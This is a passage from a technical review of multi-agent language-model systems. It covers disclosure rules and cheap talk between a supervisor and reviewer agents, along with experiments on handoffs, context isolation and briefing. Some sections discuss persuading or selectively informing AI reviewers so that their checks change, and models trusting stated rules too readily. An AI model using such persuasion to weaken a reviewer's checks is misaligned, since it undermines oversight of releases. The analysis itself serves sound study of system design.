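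If the brief leaves out the earlier check's result, the reviewer expects a check to be worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. This is more than the check costs, so the reviewer checks every release. If the brief says that the earlier check passed, a second check is worth only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the reviewer skips it. Half of all releases fall in this second group, and one in ten of them ships with a fault, which is 5% of all releases.

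| | Reviewer told the earlier result | Reviewer told nothing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Releases checked | 50% | 100% |
| Releases shipped with a missed fault | 5% | 0% |
| Reviewer's average payoff | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reviewer is better off with the information, as Blackwell's theorem implies, but whoever has to deal with the missed faults is worse off. Withholding the result adds half a check per release, at a cost of 0.5, and prevents 0.05 missed faults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs the company more than 10, whereas the reviewer values catching one at 4. If the company also valued it at 4, their goals would not conflict, the reviewer would be right to skip the second check, and there would be no reason to withhold the result.

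Silence works only if the supervisor withholds both passes and failures. If it reports only failures, a reviewer that understands this will treat silence as a pass and stop checking. The supervisor has little incentive to break its silence. Revealing a failure wouldn't change anything, since the reviewer checks anyway, and revealing a pass would make the outcome worse. Silence is therefore easier to maintain than the three-in-seven rule.

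A designer could also remove the conflict. If catching a fault were worth at least 10 to the reviewer, it would check even after a pass, and the supervisor could tell it everything. With a language model, the closest equivalent may be an explicit instruction to check every release, whatever earlier reviewers found. Trying that first would be sensible because the reviewer could then use the earlier result to decide where to look.

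*On Transparency in Organizations* (Jehiel, 2015) gives a general reason to doubt that full transparency is best when an agent's effort is hidden. If a fully informed agent would take the same action in at least two different situations, then, except in special cases, the principal does better under some policy that withholds information than by telling the agent everything. This condition will often hold when the principal knows many things and the agent has only one choice to make, such as how hard to work.

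Jehiel's *Transparency in organization*, a summary of the work, applies the theorem to a principal that knows how difficult a task is and how good the monitoring is. A specialist might put the same effort into a hard task with close monitoring as into an easy one with loose monitoring. If so, telling it exactly which situation it faces would probably not be the best policy. The theorem doesn't show that complete silence is best, or which facts to withhold. Its condition isn't necessary either, since silence helps in the release example even though the reviewer acts differently after a pass and a failure.

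### What a biased specialist can credibly report

Goals can also differ when a specialist reports to the supervisor. For example, a security reviewer might want the supervisor to treat every fault as slightly more serious than it is. Economists call the reviewer's report cheap talk if the reviewer can write anything without penalty.

Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a sender effectively reports only a range in which the true value lies. In the standard example, the severity of a fault is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The supervisor wants its response to match the severity, and the reviewer wants the response to be higher by a fixed bias b. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it prefers.

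An exact report can't be credible. If the supervisor took every number at face value, a reviewer with a bias of 0.05 that found a severity of 0.57 would write 0.62. Broad categories are more credible because exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which may overshoot what the reviewer wants. At the border between two categories, the reviewer must be indifferent between them. This makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b, and n categories are possible only if

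2n(n − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the reviewer can send at most three distinguishable messages:

| Report | True severity | Supervisor's response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Minor | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Serious | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

With three categories, the supervisor's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had no report. Three is the maximum, but there are also equilibria with fewer categories, including one in which the supervisor ignores the reviewer, according to Columbia University lecture notes on the model. That equilibrium is the only one once the bias reaches 0.25.

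A longer report form wouldn't solve this problem, because the reviewer's incentives limit how much detail it gives. Evidence could solve it. A report that includes the failing request is no longer cheap talk, because the supervisor can run the request again. In this model, the reviewer itself would gain from a binding promise to tell the truth, because vague reports raise its own expected loss from 0.0025 to about 0.018.

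### Facts that everyone hears

Information can do harm simply because everybody gets it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an early example, which *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes as the loss of opportunities for insurance. Suppose one of two contractors will lose $100, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Both would agree in advance to split the loss. If a public announcement names the loser first, the other contractor has no reason to agree. In a passage quoted in *social value of homo economicus* (2009), Hirshleifer wrote that a community should pay nothing for all its members to learn the future at once.

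This is rarely a problem within a system run by one supervisor. Two specialists might agree to share their computing allowances before they know whose task is harder, but the supervisor can usually reallocate the allowances itself. The effect is more likely to matter when the agents belong to different owners.

Morris and Shin studied another kind of harm. In their model, many agents try to estimate the same quantity. Each has a private signal, and all of them see a public one. Each agent wants to be close to the truth, but also close to the other agents' answers, with a weight r between 0 and 1 on agreement. The public signal helps an agent predict what the others will say, so all the agents rely on it too much. Each one's answer is

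[α × public signal + β(1 − r) × private signal] / [α + β(1 − r)],

where α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals (one divided by the variance of the error). An agent that cared only about the truth would use the same formula with r = 0.

For example, suppose the private signal has precision 1, the public signal has precision 1/8, and r = 0.75. Agents would minimise their error by giving the public signal a ninth of the weight, but they give it a third. Their average squared error is 1 without the public signal and 1.33 with it. A supervisor that sends a rough guess to all its specialists could do similar damage if they gain from agreeing with one another.

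A later reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that their model in fact favours transparency. The formula partly supports this reading. Making the public signal more precise can increase the error only if its precision is less than an eighth of the private signal's, and a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none. The effect is therefore a minor concern for a supervisor that knows more than its specialists, but a greater one for a supervisor that circulates an early guess to better-informed specialists.

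### How well language models fit the theory

The persuasion results assume that the supervisor can commit to a disclosure rule, that the specialist updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that the supervisor knows the specialist's goals. Language models only partly meet these conditions.

A developer could commit the supervisor to the three-in-seven rule by writing it into ordinary code and describing it in the reviewer's prompt. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) has language models play the prosecutor and the judge in natural language. The prosecutor openly concedes clear cases of innocence, which makes the judge more willing to believe it in doubtful ones. According to He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, this method puts the disclosure rule in the judge's prompt before the conversation starts. A supervisor model that writes each brief afresh has made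 no such commitment. With context isolation, the specialist also can't learn from experience how honest the supervisor usually is.

He and colleagues wanted to avoid the advance commitment, so their persuader describes its own honesty during the conversation. For example, a car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that the seller is lying. In tests where the persuader knew the listener's payoffs, GPT-5 won acceptance in 98% of cases when it stated such a rule and showed the calculation, compared with 63% for ordinary persuasion. The small model Qwen3-0.6B did not benefit, winning acceptance in 51% of cases with this method and 55% with ordinary persuasion.

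He and colleagues attribute the gains to genuine Bayesian reasoning. But nothing forced the persuader to follow the rule it announced, so in theory the announcement was cheap talk. The message also told the listener what to conclude. The high success rate may therefore mean that models trust a stated rule too readily, which would be a weakness in a reviewer.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far one model could move another's opinion on a seven-point scale, using 475 claims from debate datasets. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. The listener made a large difference, as the same persuader moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48 in a single round. These are small, older models, and a shift of opinion on a debating topic doesn't show whether a model weighed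 evidence correctly. Still, the differences suggest that a supervisor can't assume two specialists will respond to the same brief in the same way.

Wording can also matter when it carries no information about the case. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models this as framing. The sender chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, before knowing the facts. The framing shifts the listener's starting belief, which the listener then updates in the normal way. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to predict how people would respond to different slogans and to search for better ones, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about how specialists respond to briefs.

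Their theory shows how sensitive persuasion can be to framing. If the disclosure rule is fixed, a tiny change in the starting belief can suddenly change the outcome. In the release example, suppose a cautious phrase in the brief lowers the reviewer's starting belief from 30% to 29%. After "go", the reviewer thinks the release is 48.8% likely to be sound, and approvals fall from 60% to zero. A supervisor that can adjust the rule along with the wording avoids this sudden drop and can also exploit favourable wording. If a remark about the team's excellent record raises the starting belief to 35%, the supervisor can say "go" for more of the unsound releases, and approvals rise to about 68%.

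A wrong guess about the reviewer's goals does similar damage. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard theory assumes the sender knows exactly what the receiver wants, which a real prosecutor might not know about a judge. If the reviewer requires a 55% chance that a release is sound, instead of 50%, the three-in-seven rule gets no approvals at all. Saying "go" for only two in seven unsound releases is safer, because any reviewer that requires a chance of 60% or less will then approve half of all releases.

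The case for withholding the earlier result depends on the same kind of guess. If catching a fault is worth 3 to the reviewer instead of 4, a check with no further information is worth only 0.9, less than its cost. The reviewer then skips every check, and 30% of releases ship with a fault. If the supervisor shares the earlier result, the reviewer still checks the releases that failed, and only 5% of releases ship with a fault.

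## Experiments on handing work between specialists: compression against loss

A relay that drops detail can't help an ideal reader, but real models sometimes work better with less to read. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) expressed this trade-off as a formula and tested it on five benchmarks. Specialists with isolated contexts usually did better than a single agent that worked through the same subtasks in one long context. Their advantage was much less reliable against a single agent that organised the work itself.

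### The information-bottleneck model

Yu and colleagues measure information in bits. The entropy of a message, written H, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the message. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a test log has some mutual information with the quality of a release.

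In their model, the team is a chain. One specialist finishes its work with a context M and writes a relay m. The next specialist has to produce a result Y from that relay and its own subtask X.

If relays can be any length, a team can copy any single agent. Suppose the single agent's run is divided into stretches, each handled by a specialist with the same model and instructions. The first specialist passes on its whole context, so the second starts with the context the single agent would have had at that point and behaves the same way. The same happens at each later boundary, and the last specialist gives the single agent's answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the important differences between teams and single agents come from what relays leave out. However, the specialists in this proof get no separate subtasks, so the proof doesn't show that splitting up the instructions is harmless.

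To score a relay, Yu and colleagues use the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for compressing a signal while keeping what matters for a particular question. The best relay minimises

I(M; m) − β I(m; Y | X).

The objective penalises the relay for every bit of the earlier context it keeps and rewards it for every bit that helps with the next subtask. The weight β sets the size of the reward. Yu and colleagues treat β as a measure of the receiving model's capability. A weak model is easily distracted, so it has a low β and benefits from heavy compression. A strong model can find the relevant information in a long record, so it has a high β and its performance drops more when something useful is missing.

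Passing on the whole context means that m = M, which gives a score of H(M) − β I(M; Y | X). Subtracting the relay's score from this gives

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ.

Here H(M | m) is the number of bits the relay removed, and Δ, the relay information loss, is the number of those bits that were useful.

For example, suppose a tester's context holds eight unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way. The security reviewer needs two of them. The tester passes on two facts, only one of which the reviewer needs. The relay has removed six bits and lost one useful bit, so the gain is 6 − β. The relay helps if β is below 6 and hurts if β is above 6. A relay with both needed facts would also remove six bits but lose no useful ones, so it would help whatever the value of β.

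A relay written for the next specialist may also drop a fact that a later one needs, such as a fact that doesn't matter to the reviewer but does matter to the lawyer who works after the reviewer.

### Eighteen comparisons

Yu and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **Single agent:** one agent gets the whole task and organises the work itself.
- **Shared context:** one agent works through a fixed series of subtasks and can see everything that came before.
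- **Isolated contexts:** a separate specialist handles each of the same subtasks, with a fresh context and any relay from earlier work.

The comparison between shared and isolated contexts is the most informative because both used the same subtasks. All three arrangements had the same maximum number of steps.

The tasks varied in how much information a relay had to carry. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an explorer finds an object and tells an executor where it is. In WebShop, a searcher summarises products for a buyer. In WorkBench, a reader that can only look things up and a writer that can only make changes handle office requests. In WideSearch, three specialists separately research a table of facts from the web. In TravelPlanner, four specialists look up transport, rooms, restaurants and attractions, and a planner writes the itinerary. Yu and colleagues scored the itineraries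 separately on common sense and on hard constraints such as the budget. This gave six measures, each tested with three models: Qwen2.5-7B (the weakest), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B (the strongest).

The table shows the gain in score from isolated contexts over shared context. The figures in brackets show the gain over the plain single agent, calculated from the reported scores.

| Measure | Information a relay must carry | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
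| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ALFWorld | Little | +0.194 (0.000) | +0.157 (−0.015) | +0.023 (−0.060) |
| WideSearch | Little | +0.079 (+0.114) | +0.063 (+0.141) | +0.028 (+0.026) |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Little | +0.011 (+0.011) | +0.183 (+0.100) | +0.028 (+0.044) |
| WebShop | Some | +0.080 (+0.050) | +0.086 (−0.050) | −0.003 (+0.003) |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Some | +0.017 (+0.017) | +0.161 (+0.116) | −0.233 (−0.177) |
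| WorkBench | A lot | −0.005 (−0.034) | −0.086 (−0.062) | −0.014 (−0.034) |

Isolation beat shared context in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all nine where little information had to be relayed. It lost all three comparisons on WorkBench, where the writer needs exact dates, record numbers and email addresses. Its largest loss was on TravelPlanner's hard constraints, which the strongest model met on 49% of trips with shared context and 26% with isolated contexts.

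Against the plain single agent, the team won ten comparisons, tied one and lost seven. The weakest model's scores on ALFWorld show why the two baselines give such different results. The single agent succeeded in 67.9% of games. Making it follow the fixed subtasks in one context reduced this to 48.5%. Isolating the specialists brought it back to 67.9%, so isolation only recovered what splitting the task had lost.

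These ALFWorld figures come from runs with worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the team beat the single agent by 0.179 with the weakest model and 0.045 with the middle one, and trailed it by 0.008 with the strongest. A better prompt for the single agent therefore removed the team's advantage.

WorkBench has 210 tasks, so the weakest model's loss is one task and the strongest model's is three. Only the middle model's loss, about 18 tasks, is substantial.

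### Where the information went missing

Two cases that Yu and colleagues describe in detail involve more than compression. In one, a traveller wants three days in Tucson for at most $1,400. With the strongest model, the shared-context agent stayed within the budget, while the team's itinerary cost $1,599. The designers had given the budget only to the final planning stage and not to any of the four search specialists, so the failure came from the choice of what to put in each brief rather than from a specialist losing the figure in a handoff.

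In the other case, a WorkBench request made on Thursday 30 November is for a task due "next Friday", counted as 8 December in the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's reader worked out the right date and tried to create the task itself, but the system blocked it because readers have no tools for making changes. The reader misunderstood the refusal and reported that no action was needed, so the writer did nothing. The relay lost the date, but the restriction on tools led to the mistake.

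The strongest model's reader took "next Friday" to mean the following day, 1 December, and the writer used that date. Yu and colleagues blame the relay's form, which had no space for the original phrase. But the writer's published prompt includes the current date and an instruction to reread the original request, so the writer probably had the information it needed to catch the mistake. The prompt also includes an instruction to trust the reader's values, which discourages checking them.

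### Two tests of the mechanism

Yu and colleagues ran two further tests of whether isolation itself caused the gains. In the first, a single agent received all the subtask instructions at once and followed them in one context. On ALFWorld without worked examples, it did worse than the plain single agent by 0.068, 0.059 and 0.194, from the weakest model to the strongest. Results on the other tasks were mixed. On WebShop, success rate changed by −0.050, −0.083 and +0.019. Yu and colleagues conclude that the plan alone doesn't explain the team's gains.

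The results support that conclusion, but they also suggest that the plan did harm. In the ALFWorld version, the first phase's instructions ban taking or moving objects, the second phase's instructions require it, and the agent sees both sets throughout. Isolation would then help by separating conflicting instructions, which has little to do with the length of the history.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. The strongest model won 70.9% of games when it got both sets of instructions together, but 88.8% with the same two phases in the main experiment's shared-context arrangement. That difference is larger than most of the gains from isolation. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) also found that requiring models to write plans in a fixed format reduced accuracy by up to 32 percentage points,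 because the models made formatting errors, not reasoning errors.

The second test removed needed facts from the relays. On ALFWorld, the explorer's relay no longer gave the object's location or condition. On WebShop, the relay kept only product names and left out prices, features and page links.

| Task and model | Success with the facts | Success without them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| ALFWorld, weakest | 0.545 | 0.530 |
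| ALFWorld, middle | 0.552 | 0.537 |
| ALFWorld, strongest | 0.895 | 0.843 |
| WebShop, middle | 0.303 | 0.225 |
| WebShop, strongest | 0.450 | 0.440 |

Performance fell each time, which is good evidence that missing facts hurt performance. But the object's location was supposed to be the main fact passed along in the ALFWorld relay, and without it each of the two weaker models completed only about two fewer of the 134 games. The executor could probably find the object again by searching the rooms.

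Even without the location, the weakest model's team won 53% of games, compared with 17.2% for the same model with shared context. Most of the benefit in that setting therefore came from the fresh context and separate instructions, and very little from the relay's content.

### How well the results fit the formula

The gain formula follows algebraically from the score that Yu and colleagues chose, so no experiment could disprove it. An experiment can only test whether relays with better scores lead to better work, which is hard to check here because nobody measured the quantities in the formula. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they treated β as a rough proxy for capability and judged each task's relay difficulty from its structure. Without measurements, it is easy to explain a team's poor result afterwards by assuming that its relays lost a lot of information.

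The formula predicts that if a relay loses something useful, the gain should shrink steadily as models get stronger. Only ALFWorld and WideSearch show a steady fall, and WideSearch used no relays. WorkBench's largest loss was with the middle model, not the strongest. These results don't decisively refute the prediction. On TravelPlanner, for example, hardly any of the weakest model's itineraries passed all the common-sense checks or all the hard constraints under any arrangement, so that model's scores could show little difference between arrangements.

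The formula also has a problem with tasks where relays have little to carry. If a relay loses nothing useful, Δ is zero and β drops out of the formula, so the gain should be unrelated to capability. Yet on ALFWorld the gain shrank from 0.194 to 0.023. Yu and colleagues attribute this to strong models benefiting less from a cleaner context. That is plausible, but the formula gives the removed context the same value for every model.

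More basically, the score treats every irrelevant bit as equally harmful. Suppose the tester's context holds 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts and the two that the reviewer needs. An empty relay removes 1,002 bits and loses two useful ones, so it scores better than the full record unless β is above 501. Adding more harmless facts to the context would favor the empty relay even more.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, found that irrelevant text interfered with following instructions in one test but had no clear effect on calculations. They gave the model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to about 63,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated prose. The model gave the wrong number in 5.5% of cases with no added text and 6% with the most. Instructions at the top also told it to put its answer on a specially marked line. It left out this line more often as the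 text grew longer, from none of the shortest cases to 25.5% of the longest. A program that reads only that line would count every answer without it as a failure.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

No one seems to have independently repeated the 18 comparisons. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether teams do better simply because they use more computation. Yu and colleagues matched the number of steps but not tokens, so their results don't settle this question.

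In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before answering. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8%, a chain of specialists 37.9% and a pair of debating agents 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the debating pair nearly matched the single agents, with 42.0% against 42.6%, but the chain was still at 38.7%. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. The comparison slightly favors the teams because the single agents usually used less of their allowance.

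The chain also lost correct answers. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right as a single agent but wrong as a chain 124 times, and the reverse happened 72 times. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final response.

Tran and Kiela then damaged the single agent's context to see when a chain would become the better choice. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This counts somewhat against the idea that teams help mainly by removing irrelevant material. The questions were short, though, and a long agent run may build up far more distracting text.

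Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, used two of the same benchmarks as Yu and colleagues. They used an automatic method to improve the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, with the same number of model calls for each search. On ALFWorld, the team won 76.9% of games and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, and the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per game. On WebShop, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be chance. The study used one small model, and its team didn't use isolated contexts joined by relays. It is therefore evidence against adding a planner and a critic, but provides little evidence about the value of compression.

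The choice of baseline matters in the wider literature as well. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. When the single model could answer several times and choose the most common answer, 53 of those wins became ties or losses. In one study of debate, for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among the five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion had made the result worse.

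Most of these results concern short questions, which leave a relay little history to remove. They cast doubt on the general claim that teams reason better, but they don't rule out that fresh contexts help on long jobs.

### Measuring the two costs separately

Anchan and Sen tested long jobs more directly. Their model compares the extra mistakes an agent makes as its context grows with the extra mistakes a handoff causes. It expresses both as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which for small values is close to the chance of failure. Researchers can measure each and then predict whether a team will do better than a single agent, which Yu and colleagues' formula doesn't allow.

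In an invented example, an agent keeps a running balance through a list of transactions. Each transaction adds 0.002 to the cost of every later step, and each handoff costs 0.02, plus 0.0015 for reading the summary. Once the list reaches 22 transactions, handing over after every transaction has a lower total cost than leaving the whole list to one agent. On a long list, the total is lower still if each agent handles about √(2 × 0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5 transactions before passing the work on.

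They tested the model on a real version of this task with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions referred back to an amount from up to 12 steps earlier, so a poor handoff note could make a later step impossible. As the context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, the single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71%. That was far worse than in the test with unrelated prose, probably because each step depended on earlier ones.

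To measure the loss from a handoff, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice, once in the original conversation and once from a note, and adjusted for the difference in context length. The loss fell from 0.077 with notes of 137 tokens to 0.036 at 183 tokens and 0.015 at 255, which suggests that slightly longer notes are worth writing. These estimates are very uncertain, and the plausible range for the 183-token estimate includes zero.

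They used these measurements to predict how often a single agent and a chain of agents, each handling five transactions, would get a whole list right. They left out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

| Transactions | Single agent: predicted | Single agent: actual | Chain: predicted | Chain: actual |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
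| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The model correctly predicted the winner each time, and its predictions were never off by more than nine percentage points. It also predicted that a single agent would do better on lists of fewer than ten transactions, but Anchan and Sen didn't test any that short. They settled some details of the analysis after the runs had finished, and they used only one fairly small AI model with little time to reason.

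Whether the chain used fewer tokens depends on whether one counts tokens read or tokens written. At 20 transactions, the chain wrote about twice as much as the single agent, mostly in handoff notes. At 100 transactions, the two wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much because it reread its growing history at every step.

### Stronger models and repeated summaries

The strongest model in Yu and colleagues' study, which has 27 billion parameters and ran in compressed form on one graphics card, is well below the best models of late 2026. Their account implies that better models should gain less from isolation, but one result with a stronger model suggests the opposite. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to work out investors' transactions from long price tables. An expert split the work by investor, with separate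 agents to extract and calculate the figures. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the cost rose only 16%. The weaker GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 22.1 to 22.6.

Anchan and Sen suggest that a fresh context can't help a model that fails at the individual steps. If so, dividing work may most benefit models that can do each step but not the whole job in one context. The expert's design also used ordinary code to coordinate the agents, so isolation may not explain all of the gain. Systems that divided the work automatically gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. A supervisor that has to divide the work itself may therefore gain much less from specialists than an expert would.

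Better models don't avoid handoff losses altogether. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a loss in all six models tested, which came from two providers. The agents had to work out general rules from evidence and pass them along a chain. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. A supervisor that keeps its specialists' full records can likewise write each new brief from them instead of from its last summary.

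## Experiments on how much context the supervisor passes down

The handoff experiments mostly compared fresh contexts with full histories, but a supervisor can also vary how much background it puts in each brief. Few experiments test this directly, and most are small. They somewhat support selecting background for each subtask, but extra material sometimes made the more capable models perform worse.

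### Three briefs on the same tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested all three policies for the brief on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. They varied only the background in the brief and kept the specialists' model, tools and standing instructions the same. They reported 86% accuracy with the instruction only, 84% with the full record and 96% with curated context.

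Two of those averages don't match the scores that the same table gives for each difficulty level. The level scores fit only one sample of 50, with 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard tasks, and they imply these totals:

| Policy | Easy (19) | Medium (27) | Hard (4) | Total correct | Reported average |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
| Full record | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
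| Curated context | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

Curated context still comes first, but by only four tasks. Even if two equally good policies disagreed on only those four tasks, one of them would win all four one time in eight. The sample also has only four hard tasks, where background might matter most, and every policy solved three of them. The test is a mild reason to prefer curated context, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the benefit.

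Ruan and colleagues say that specialists given only an instruction failed because they lacked details and results from earlier steps. They say the full record caused failures by bringing in irrelevant material and worsening the usual decline in performance in long contexts. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many failures had each cause. The instruction-only specialists also had more context than the name suggests, because the published prompt for GAIA specialists includes the user's original question.

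One worked case shows what curated context can contain. The question was how many figures in a museum's set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. The supervisor suggested the wrong catalogue numbers in its first brief, then told the next specialist not to use them. The fifth specialist ran out of time after finding that long sleeves covered the snake's hands, and the supervisor included this finding in the sixth brief. The supervisor gave the correct answer, 11, on its tenth turn. Much of the useful background was a short list of dead ends and partial findings that a specialist given only a bare instruction would have had to rediscover.

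### The full record for one agent

A system can also give the full record only to the agents that most need it. In *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025) tried this on TravelPlanner, the trip-planning benchmark from the handoff experiments. Four specialists again do the searches, but they discuss the trip in a conversation that every agent can read. The software also copies their search results into a notebook that only the planning agents at the end can read. The supervisor, which chooses which agent speaks next, sees the conversation but not the notebook.

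The first comparison used GPT-4o and a fixed speaking order, with no supervisor:

| Measure | Conversation only | With notebook |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Plans that met every constraint | 1.25% | 5.00% |
| Plans that met all the user's own constraints | 5.00% | 13.75% |
| Individual user constraints met | 12.90% | 39.78% |

Before the notebook, 17.5% of plans named at least one thing that wasn't in the database, such as a hotel or flight. The notebook removed more than half of the errors in flight numbers. The scores move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests there were 80 tasks. If so, the first row shows a rise from one plan to four. The third row is stronger evidence because it covers many more constraints.

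Exact names and prices did not pass reliably through the conversation, and giving the last agent the original results fixed much of the problem. No version of the system let every agent read the notebook, so it is unknown whether keeping it from the other agents helped.

Adding the supervisor raised the share of plans that met every constraint from 5% to 6.25% with GPT-4o and from 15% to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4. The supervisor found the weak parts of a plan without reading the search results, and mostly sent work back to the transport and hotel specialists. The failure rate on hotel constraints fell from 24.5% to 11%. However, the back-and-forth reduced the share of tasks on which the Claude system delivered a plan from 96.25% to 87.5%.

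### Current demand or a five-week history

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) varied what a supervisor shares in the Beer Game, a classic management exercise. Language models played a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each of which decides every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Spare stock and late orders both cost money, shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Small changes in demand can therefore grow into very large orders at the factory.

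The supervisor could see the whole chain and share information, but it made no decisions. When it shared only the current week's customer demand, total costs fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. When it shared five weeks of demand and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

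Long and colleagues give no figures for that second result, and costs vary widely between identical games. Over 30 games without a supervisor, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 with a standard deviation of 1,772. If the other conditions also had 30 games each, its 18% saving is less than two standard errors, and Qwen's 7% saving is about one. A moderate difference between the two messages could therefore easily be due to chance.

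GPT-4o mini also had far more room to improve, because GPT-5 mini's costs were already 70% lower with no shared information. The history and analysis lowered GPT-4o mini's costs to roughly GPT-5 mini's starting level.

### Why extra context might hurt a stronger model

The capability-weighted relay model from the handoff experiments predicts the opposite pattern, with extra context helping strong models more than weak ones.

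Differences in the kind of information passed down may explain much of the conflict between these results. The relays in the handoff experiments carried specific facts that the next specialist needed, such as record numbers and email addresses. In the standard Beer Game, customers order 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. If the information tests used this pattern, current demand was nearly enough to predict future demand, and the history added little beyond a record of one jump. An analysis of volatility might even have led a player to stock up for swings that never came.

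The analysis also did part of the players' reasoning for them. An ideal reader would do equally well with or without someone else's analysis of data it already has. A weak model may need the help, but a stronger one may follow the analysis instead of making a better calculation of its own.

In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in data analysis. They tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks, with and without a written description of the data. The description explained what each source contains, how to read it and how the sources relate to each other. It contained no answers and came with an instruction to check everything.

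The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, normally inspect the data before they answer. When given the description, Opus stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had previously used them, and started using them in only 11. In the runs where the three models stopped inspecting the data, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

In a sample of 100 answers that went from right to wrong, the description had misled the model in only 2, while in 25 the model had stopped checking. Sourati and colleagues illustrate the failure to check with a description that correctly says a table lists a price for each product. A model might use that column to answer without opening the table, and so miss a second column of discounted prices.

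The description lowered the three strong models' scores by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which scored much lower without it, gained 4.6 points and gave up less often. The effect is in the same direction as in the Beer Game, but the two settings are only loosely comparable because a Beer Game player has no files to inspect.

Model strength alone is probably not enough to decide how much context to pass down. GPT-4o mini, the middle model in the handoff comparisons, did better there with isolated contexts on five of six measures, but in the Beer Game it gained more from added information than any other model. The two studies also used "advanced" to mean different things. The best Beer Game player, Qwen-3 4B, had about a seventh as many parameters as the strongest model in the handoff comparisons.

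### When handing work to specialists pays

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether to use specialists at all. A planner without tools split each question among specialists for files, code, databases and searches. Each specialist had its own context and returned a condensed result, which a verifier accepted or sent back.

The seven models and five benchmarks give 35 combinations. Where a single agent scored 45% or less, specialists raised accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations, by 14 points on average. Where the single agent scored above 45%, specialists lowered accuracy in 13 of 17 combinations, with an average change of −4.7 points. Kim and colleagues had found the same threshold in 2025.

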